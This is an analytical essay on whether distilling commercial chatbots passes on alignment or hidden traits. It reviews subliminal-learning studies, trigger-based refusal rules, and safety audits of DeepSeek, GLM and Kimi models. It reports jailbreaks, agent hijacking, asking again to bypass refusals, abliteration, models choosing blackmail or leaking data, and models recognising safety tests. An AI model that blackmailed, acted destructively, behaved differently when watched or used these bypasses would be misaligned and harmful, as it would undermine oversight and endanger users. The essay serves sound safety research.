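But a customer can buy ethical advice as easily as refusals, since both are text. The small team could ask Claude how a nurse should deal with a colleague who steals painkillers, or what to tell a friend who wants to read a partner's messages. Claude would weigh the interests of the people involved and explain its recommendation. Some traits can pass to a student through data that seems unrelated to them, but here the answers would include the reasons.

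It is uncertain whether a student would act on them. Anthropic ran its experiments on Claude models, which were far more capable than most students and had already had extensive alignment training. Such a model may need only a reminder of principles it already applies elsewhere, whereas a small base model would have to learn the principles from the advice. Pathmanathan and Huang's students saw explicit reasoning about safety in every example, and many still gave unsafe answers that resembled their old ones. The distilled models that refused a third of harmless moral questions may have had the opposite problem, treating any mention of wrongdoing as a reason to refuse.

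A fair test would train one copy of a base model on Claude's refusals and another on its advice about dilemmas, with the same number of tokens for each. It would then give both copies requests with misleading wording, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process and a poisoner's question written to sound like a chemistry student's. If the second copy did better on both kinds of request, it would have learned something about the reasons behind Claude's answers from the answers alone.

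## Which hidden traits pass from teacher to student

A student model can also pick up traits that are not visible in its teacher's answers. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model trained only on lists of numbers generated by its teacher had picked up the teacher's preference for a particular animal, an effect they called subliminal learning. If alignment passed to students in the same way, a developer could get some of it without sending the chatbot any harmful requests, but hidden flaws would pass too.

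### A favourite animal in a list of numbers

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They give the teacher a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues random sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550". The researchers filter out replies that contain anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and train the student on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats. They then ask the student each of 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times.

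In one test with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student, training the student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves raised the share of its answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in Qwen.

The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They got the 50.4% with the best of eight sizes for the added set, while the size Cloud and colleagues had used gave 20.8%. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared. It nearly disappeared, at 12.9%, when they tested the student without Qwen's usual system prompt, which had been present during training.

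### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, a and b. The numbers it outputs depend on a + b, and its preference for owls depends only on a. Giving the teacher a preference for owls raises a by 1, which also raises its numbers by 1. The student starts from the original parameters and is trained only on the teacher's numbers. Because a and b affect the numbers equally, training raises both equally until each has risen by 0.5. The student then matches the teacher's numbers and has half of the teacher's preference for owls.

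The same reasoning applies to a real network, at least for one small training step. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. The trait changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ. A step of size η towards those outputs, with squared error as the penalty, moves the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

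Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

This is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the training text is about. If the trait affects the text at all, the step moves the student towards it.

The argument fails if the student has a different base model from the teacher. In the tiny model, the student's numbers might depend on two other parameters, *c* and *d*, so copying the teacher would change those and not *a*. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect fell almost to zero when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o.

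The theory is also incomplete for models that do share a base. It describes training by plain gradient descent, but in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) could not produce the effect in language models that way. They needed LoRA and an optimizer that scales each parameter's updates separately.

Most developers who train on a commercial chatbot's answers start from a different base model than the chatbot's. A Chinese company that trains its own model on Claude's solutions to equations, or a university that trains Llama on them, therefore can't count on the solutions to pass on Claude's honesty. It also has less reason to fear that they will pass on Claude's hidden faults. Teacher and student do share a base when a customer pays OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4.1 on answers that GPT-4.1 wrote.

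### Sentiment that crosses model families

Ordinary answers can pass on more hidden traits than numbers can. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher, either Google's Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, briefly answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts. A system prompt also told the teacher to write with a positive sentiment towards a target such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "sterling", then had another model remove any answer in which it detected the slightest favour towards the target. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers. For example, one teacher answered a prompt to explain what an API is with "A software intermediary."

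The sentiment still passed in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. After training on nine-tenths of Gemma's pro-Reagan answers, GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80% of the time when asked for a favourite. Students trained on answers written without the instruction almost never named the targets. When another model reworded every answer before training, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time. Rewording reduced admiration for Stalin more, from 33% to 8%.

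Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn many of the same associations from their original training text. A teacher that is fond of Britain might write "bin liners" where another would write "trash bags". Both filters missed an answer with that wording. A further check caught it, but students trained on the remaining answers still picked up the sentiment. Open-ended prompts, which give a teacher more room for such habits, also passed on the sentiment much better. The student named the target more than half the time with 5,000 open-ended prompts, but less than 20% of the time with 5,000 moderately open-ended ones.

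Borrowed alignment might pass between unrelated models this way. The effect depended more on the share of biased answers in the data than on their number, and when a start-up buys all its data from one chatbot, every training answer carries that chatbot's habits. But an instruction to favour Reagan is cruder than RLHF, and a model's stated favourite is probably easier to shift than its tendency to be honest.

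### Agents that learn from harmless work

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for similar effects in agents, which are models that act through software tools. They trained a Llama teacher to delete files and accounts, had it plan safe tasks such as writing reports, and threw out every plan that mentioned deletion. A Llama student trained on the rest chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, up from 1.2%.

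Some of that increase was unrelated to deletion. A student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks reached 16.4%, apparently because the student had learned to act immediately instead of investigating. The researchers then let the agents investigate first, and executed the actions they chose. The student whose teacher favored deletion destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format.

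The evidence for transfer between families is weaker. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher rose from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but one of its three training runs ended below the starting rate. That 9.3-point rise is also smaller than the 15.2 points the Llama student gained from a teacher with no deletion habit. In a smaller test of 20 tasks, the Qwen student used the teacher's preferred shell command 45% of the time, up from zero.

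Training on agent data can also lead to misbehaviour unlike anything in the data. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 sequences of tool calls written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some included hostile acts, such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario, the trained model leaked confidential information 24.9% of the time, up from 4.6%. Removing the hostile acts from the data lowered the rate only to 24.6%. Training on sequences that were harmless from the start led to a rate of 15.5%, or 11.0% if Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them.

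Training on harmless work by a carefully aligned chatbot therefore more than doubled the rate of leaking. The increase may have causes other than a hidden tendency passed on from Claude. The sequences contained no reasoning, so the student may have learned to act without thinking. Harmless training data can also erode safe behaviour whoever writes it, and a public tool-use dataset raised the rate of leaking to 7.3%. The misbehaviour was also narrow, as the trained models blackmailed someone in fewer than 3% of runs and never schemed in a separate set of tests. Dixit used a single prompt for each main scenario, so different wording might change the figures.

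### Good dispositions and bad ones

Most of these experiments give the teacher a bad or arbitrary trait, but Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, compared a good disposition with its opposite. They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same 22 situations, most of which involved a conflict between an agent's goals and other people's interests. One version learned to accept harm and the other to avoid it. Both versions and the unmodified model then answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only the questions that all three could answer correctly. They used these answers to train three students, each built on a different base model from the teacher's.

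The table shows how often each model avoided harm in ManagerBench, a test in which an agent can advance its goal by putting people at risk.

| Model | Before training | Unmodified teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | – | 50.6% | 24.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
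| Granite 4.1 8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

Harm avoidance and harm acceptance both passed to all three students, although the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. Harm avoidance passed at least as readily as harm acceptance. The harm-avoiding teacher scored only 5.7 points above the unmodified teacher, but its students scored 7 to 13 points above the unmodified teacher's students. The harm-accepting teacher scored 25.7 points below the unmodified teacher, and its students scored 6 to 17 points below the unmodified teacher's students.

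The effects were weaker with Mistral Small as the teacher. Its harm-avoiding version made two of the three students more careful than its unmodified version did, and its harm-accepting version made none of them clearly less careful.

The students may have learned general caution more than concern for people. Students of the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher also gave up their goals more often when only property was at risk. Qwen2.5 pursued its goal in 93.5% of those cases before training and 85.4% afterwards.

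The results for the unmodified teacher are the closest to what a commercial chatbot's customer would get. This teacher had no special disposition, but its ordinary science answers still raised the students' scores by 10 to 21 points. Better reasoning might explain part of the gain. However, the unmodified Mistral teacher lowered Qwen2.5's score from 35.3% to 26.6%, so answers from an aligned model don't reliably make a student more careful. Tang and Yen tested only one disposition and only open-weight teachers, so it remains unknown whether, for example, Claude's candour about uncertainty would pass to a student in the same way.

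### How a trait gets into unrelated text

A trait can appear in text as many small changes in word choice. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the difference in each answer's log-probability between a biased system prompt and a neutral one. Averaged over the biased teacher's answers, this difference is a KL divergence, so it is above zero whenever the bias changes the distribution of answers. Suppose a teacher prompted to love owls writes a certain number 12% of the time instead of 10%. The average difference is only about 0.002 per number, but it adds up to about 210 over 10,000 sequences of ten numbers.

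Liu and colleagues saw the same build-up during training. The gap for a single example only weakly predicted how far one training step on it would move the student towards the trait, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.27. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Part of that increase comes from averaging over each group, which removes noise.

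Some tokens carry more of the signal than others. Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced subliminal learning to divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. In Tang and Yen's data, these were about 2% of all tokens. Leaving them out of training cut the difference between students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers from 23.5 to 9.5 points for Granite, and from 27.7 to 19.6 for Qwen2.5. Leaving out the same number of other tokens had no such effect. The rest of the signal must be elsewhere in the answers. The signal also survived when Tang and Yen had another model reword the answers.

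Blank and colleagues found that a system prompt about loving cats shifts a teacher model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training a student on numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Their account also predicts which traits will fail to pass. For example, pushing a model in its raccoon direction didn't make it name raccoons, and neither did training it on numbers from a teacher prompted to love raccoons. Different models represent the same idea in different directions, which would explain why it matters that teacher and student share a base model.

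A single direction explains transfer between model families less well than transfer within one. Draganov and colleagues generated answers by pushing the teacher in such a direction. Even though they kept answers that openly praised the target, in most settings the students named the target or something close to it less than 20% of the time. Traits probably pass through both a code specific to one base model and habits of wording that many models share. A start-up that trains Llama on Claude's answers can benefit only from the shared habits.

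### Broad traits and conditional rules

Some traits leave most of a teacher's answers unchanged. Suppose a teacher refuses any prompt that contains a secret word and otherwise writes exactly as it did before. If no training prompt contains that word, the teacher's answers are the same as those of a model without the trait, so a student can't learn the trait from them, however many there are.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule of this kind with a broader change. The teachers were a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion. The researchers trained some copies on questions from two science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and others to refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The students came from the same model families and were the same size or smaller. They learned from 3,000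 number sequences or 3,000 harmless Dolly questions, either by imitating sampled text or by logit distillation on the teacher's 1,000 most likely tokens.

The table gives averages over four students. The last two columns show how often the students refused prompts that contained a trigger.

| What the student learned from | GPQA score | ARC score | Refusals, most successful trigger | Refusals, all four triggers |
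|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Sampled number sequences | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Sampled answers to Dolly questions | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Probabilities on number prompts | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Probabilities on Dolly questions | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% | 31.0% |

Average test scores rose with every method. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts with a trigger, but students trained on sampled text learned essentially none of this behavior. Students trained by logit distillation on the Dolly questions often did learn it, and one Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time.

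The most successful trigger was a combination of common words, including "name", "difference" and "many", which the students had also seen separately in the Dolly questions. The other triggers were a made-up word, "BadMagic", and two five-digit numbers. With those, students refused about 22% of the time after logit distillation on the same questions.

The evidence about test scores is weaker than it looks in the table. The students started near chance on GPQA, which has four choices per question, and a gain of three points is about six questions. The smallest student scored 29.8% after training on numbers from a GPQA-trained teacher and 28.3% after training on numbers from an ordinary one. The ARC result is more convincing, since the same student scored 56.3% with an ARC-trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% with an ordinary teacher's. That student and its teacher had different base models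 from the same family, so a shared base may not always be necessary. The numbers barely improved the Gemma students' ARC scores, but the Gemma teacher had no new skill to pass on, since its own score fell slightly after ARC training.

Other experiments support the distinction between broad traits and conditional rules. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to destroy things only after a trigger phrase, and its students inherited none of this behaviour, although the teacher had only partly learned the rule. Draganov and colleagues passed on a conditional preference by putting hints of the condition in the data. They had Gemma reword half the prompts with a pro-Reagan slant and answer those prompts with a pro-Catholic slant. The students then favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan.

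But a rule can slightly affect a teacher's outputs even where it doesn't apply. "BadMagic" is very unlikely to have appeared in any Dolly question, yet logit distillation still passed on some of the rule, so the rule must have changed the teacher's probabilities on ordinary questions. Sampled answers reflect those probabilities too, but perhaps 3,000 samples were too few to show the effect. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), the measured effect of a hidden trait grew from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. Mansurov and colleagues also trained all of these students' parameters, and doing so made subliminal learning disappear in Nief and colleagues' tests.

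### Whether refusal is a conditional rule

Refusing harmful requests differs in several ways from responding to a planted trigger, though it looks like a conditional rule because a chatbot refuses only in certain situations.

A customer knows what triggers a chatbot's refusals and can easily send it a few thousand harmful requests, whereas nobody would type a made-up trigger like "BadMagic" by chance. Harmful requests also share a meaning that a base model has probably learned from its original text, so a student can generalise from the examples it sees to other harmful requests, which it can't do with a made-up word.

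Refusal also comes in degrees. The caution that makes a chatbot refuse to help a poisoner may also make it tell someone with a wasp sting when to see a doctor, so ordinary answers can contain some of that caution. Alignment training changes a chatbot's answers to many kinds of questions, whereas someone who plants a trigger tries to leave the teacher's answers unchanged when the trigger is absent.

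König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, showed that a teacher's weakened tendency to refuse can pass to a student through harmless answers. They suppressed refusal in Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 by altering the models' internal activity, collected their answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on those answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered Qwen teacher. The Llama student complied with 33%, but Llama students stayed safe when their teachers' refusal was less strongly suppressed.

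In that experiment, refusal behaved much like a broad trait, but the researchers had altered the teacher's activity on every answer, including the harmless ones. They did not try a random alteration of the same strength, which might also have damaged the students. Each teacher and its student were also built on the same base model.

For a start-up, it matters more whether harmless answers can strengthen refusals in a student with a different base model. Tang and Yen's results give little evidence that they can. The unmodified Qwen3-32B had a harmful compliance rate of 29% on SORRY-Bench. After the students were trained on its science answers, Granite's rate fell from 33% to 25% and Ministral's from 68% to 58%, but Qwen2.5's rose from 34% to 49%. Even Granite probably didn't inherit its improvement, because its rate also fell to 25% when it learned from Mistral Small, which complied with 54%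 of the requests.

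## How safe the released models trained this way are

Anthropic claimed that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" American safeguards, by which it meant those that stop people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. The claim is about finished products, which go through far more training than the student models in most experiments. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it published no tests of their models alongside the claim, but government institutes and independent auditors have tested several Chinese models. The newer ones refuse many openly harmful requests but often help when a harmful task looks like ordinary technical work.

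### Tests of DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In one test, it combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, answered 94% of the requests, while the American models answered 8%. The requests covered subjects including phishing and malware, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

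CAISI also tested the models as agents and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details.

CAISI is not neutral either. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American companies may already have trained their models to resist a well-known jailbreak. But a gap between 94% and 8% is too wide to dismiss for these reasons.

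Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with clearly malicious or unauthorised cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public attacks hijacked it when it was acting as an agent, although it resisted custom-made attacks less well than the American models.

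GLM-5.2 was much more willing to help when a request stated no harmful purpose. CAISI asked it to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks in ten tasks, and it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or in biology with both harmful and legitimate uses.

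Other Chinese models behaved similarly on hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mainly when asked to work out how a program functions without its source code. The British testers got past these refusals by simply asking again, as they report in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

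Security professionals do this kind of work every day, so a model that helps with it may be doing what its developer intended. *Open models recap*, by Lambert and Brand, describes an attack on Hugging Face by an AI agent in July 2026. The company tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM instead. A low refusal rate on technical tasks is therefore harder to interpret than a low refusal rate on requests that mention a victim.

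### An audit that complicates the picture

One small audit found Kimi K3 about as resistant to misuse as some American models. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 in two setups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with reasoning on and a filter screening requests. In the other, another company hosted the released parameters with reasoning off and no filter.

Without the filter, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and 4% of harmless ones. On StrongREJECT, where 0 is safest and 1 is worst, K3 scored 0.05, the same as GPT-4o. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.03 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.20. DeepSeek may have improved its refusals since R1-0528, or these prompts may be easier to resist than CAISI's jailbreak.

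The models differed much more on other tests. The table shows how often each one used blackmail in a fictional scenario, how it scored on a test of honesty under pressure, and how often it said it was being tested.

| Model | Blackmail | Honesty | Said it was a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, hosted by Moonshot | 4% | 94% | 69% |
| Kimi K3, no filter or reasoning | 22–26% | 51% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 54% | 0% |
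| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 85% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 43% | 1% |

K3's results vary so much from row to row that any single score for it is misleading. Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning at the same time, so the audit can't show which had the larger effect.

The blackmail scenario comes from published research by Anthropic. Agarwal read 100 of K3's responses, and all of them identified the scenario as a test. More than half named Anthropic. This might explain some of K3's good behaviour, but identifying the test was not enough to prevent blackmail, because K3 without reasoning usually identified it and still chose blackmail about a quarter of the time.

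*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when someone is evaluating them. This is a problem for safety tests because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is in ordinary use.

### Models with filters and models without

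In its safeguards tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models as the public gets them, with any separate filters their owners had added. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without such filters, as someone who had downloaded them would. This fairly compares what an attacker would encounter, but it is a poor test of what the models themselves had learned. Suppose Claude and a Chinese model each answer 30% of dangerous biology questions, and a filter blocks nine-tenths of Claude's answers. Claude would then score 3% and the Chinese model 30%, even if the Chinese model had copied Claude's refusals perfectly.

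In the joint test of Kimi K3, the institutes switched off the American models' filters to measure what the models could do. The test's results therefore can't show whether K3 refuses less than an American model would.

Anthropic's claim is strongest for filters, because a student model can't copy them and anyone who downloads a model can run it without one. But the phrase "lack necessary safeguards", also from Anthropic's announcement, is too strong if it means that these models never refuse requests themselves. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both refuse most openly malicious requests, regardless of where they learned to do so.

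### Why the tests can't show what copying did

It is uncertain whether, or how much, the tested models learned from American chatbots. The developers publish little about their training data. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a summary of an earlier Kimi model, lists the collection and labelling of that model's training data as "Undisclosed".

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, lists versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the alleged teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and says Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies say DeepSeek collected the data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have been used to train R1-0528,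 the model that answered 94% of CAISI's malicious requests, because DeepSeek released it in May 2025. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said that evidence of distillation was lacking for Kimi K3.

Even if the agencies are right about every company, the models' safety may have come from a source other than the chatbots' outputs. Zhipu trained its next model, GLM-5.3, to find and exploit security flaws, then held back the parameters for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report that Zhipu also trained the model to reject malicious tasks. If GLM-5.3 refuses to help a hacker, Zhipu's own training is probably the reason. Its predecessor may have helped with attacks because Zhipu had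 not yet tried to stop it.

Some behaviour clearly does not come from an American teacher model. In CAISI's tests on political questions, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. Moonshot may have trained the model to do this, or the model may have learned it from censored Chinese websites. A developer that can shape its model's political answers can also strengthen or weaken its refusals.

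Finding a comparison model that had learned nothing from a chatbot would also be hard. DeepSeek says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books to train V3's base model, with no synthetic data. But it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, according to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*.

A convincing test would require the developer to train one copy of a base model on a chatbot's answers and another copy on answers from elsewhere, then give both the same reinforcement learning and safety training. If the first copy refused more often, the chatbot's answers would be the likely cause. Only a company like Moonshot could run this experiment on a model of K3's size, and it has little reason to publish the result. Brand makes the same point about a similar experiment on capabilities, arguing that a company that published one would have to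 reveal how it got the data.

Without such a test, people disagree about whether copying makes the world's models safer or more dangerous, and whether it makes them too similar.

### Whether copying spreads good conduct

On the hopeful view, copying gives some good behaviour to models whose developers would never have paid for it. A start-up that can't afford contractors might otherwise release a model with hardly any alignment training. If it copies Claude, its users may at least get a model that is polite, admits some of its mistakes and declines some dangerous requests.

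Kevin Xu's essay in the newsletter Interconnected supports part of this argument. Xu visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026 and found no established industry like the American one, in which companies such as Scale and Surge pay skilled people to label and evaluate data. One team had tried local suppliers and found their work too poor to be worth the money. Xu concludes that independent laboratories distil American models because they are short of good data, and that laboratories inside large technology companies have less need to.

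But Xu doesn't claim that copying makes models behave better. According to the essay, laboratories want reasoning that will help them train particular skills, "Nothing more, nothing less." Anthropic has since accused Alibaba, one of those large companies, of the biggest campaign, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The shortage also may not last, since by July Lambert and Brand were hearing of new Chinese companies that sold training data.

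Copied refusals reach a model's users only if the developer collects them and keeps them through later training. A developer who cares enough to do that doesn't need Claude, because public collections of harmful requests and safe replies are free to download. Shang and colleagues used such collections to teach their ordinary safe models to refuse. The case that copied refusals make models safer is stronger for small teams that train on conversations shared by the public, which already contain some refusals.

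### Whether skills spread faster than safeguards

The opposite view is that developers copy what makes a model useful but not what makes it safe. Better coding improves a model's benchmark scores and attracts customers, while refusing to write malware usually does neither. The British institute's measurements give this view some support. In 2025, the best open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, but GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were only 4 to 7 months behind. Over the same period, safeguards did little to stop the open models from carrying out the institute's hacking tasks.

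These skills are now good enough to do damage. The two institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed 17 steps on average and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be much harder for K3 to attack.

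A provider's filters might slow the spread of dangerous skills to other models, as well as the use of those skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 is weak at advanced hacking because Claude's filters block answers on the subject, which would leave Moonshot few to copy. K3 scored 32% on a test of developing attacks, compared with 76% for the leading American models, and never reached the most serious level, full control of the target.

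This explanation is plausible but speculative, and the results for GLM-5.2 are evidence against it. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. It was similar at hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. If filters had kept hacking skills out of its training data, GLM-5.2 should have been further behind at hacking than overall. K3 may have looked weak partly because the American models had just improved so much. The British institute says two of them, released in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded.

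A stronger objection is that the skills may not have spread through copying. Brand thinks a model's strongest abilities come from its developer's own reinforcement learning. If so, stopping distillation might make Chinese models only slightly less capable and slightly less polite.

Releasing the parameters also creates much of the danger, no matter how the developer trained the model. CAISI points out that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, for example by "abliteration", which edits the parameters responsible for them. A model that had copied all of Claude's refusals would be just as easy to alter. Copying safeguards more faithfully would protect people from careless users, but not from a determined attacker.

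### Whether copied models share the same flaws

A third worry is that models copied from the same few chatbots will make the same mistakes. A jailbreak that worked on one might work on all of them, and a student model used as a judge might overlook errors that it shares with the model it is judging. One plausible mechanism is that students pick up traits from apparently neutral answers. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, student models acquired a bias in favor of Ronald Reagan this way, even when the answers came from a different model family.

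The released models have behaved differently from one another in safety tests so far. The agencies say that both DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, but in Agarwal's audit DeepSeek V4 Pro chose blackmail in 98% of runs and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 4% to 26%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried, whereas an earlier DeepSeek model was far easier to hijack than American ones. If these companies did train on the same model's answers, their models still respond differently to pressure. These tests cover only a few behaviours, though, and models that differ on blackmail could still share many smaller habits.

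Shared mistakes are a better measure of similarity than shared correct answers, because any two good models will agree on most easy questions. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. If the three wrong choices were also equally likely, the models would give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or about 1.3% of all questions. A much higher rate of shared wrong answers, such as 8%, would show that their mistakes were related.

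Shared mistakes wouldn't prove that a student model had copied its teacher, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and both models were trained on much of the same web text. Researchers would need an equally accurate model trained on a different teacher's outputs. If the student shared 8% of its mistakes with its own teacher but only 5% with the other model's teacher, copying could account for the extra three percentage points.

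Even then, the extra similarity would not necessarily be bad. Most people would want both models to refuse to help a poisoner. A shared habit becomes dangerous when it is a mistake nobody has noticed, and testing one model against another is a poor way to find a mistake they both make.
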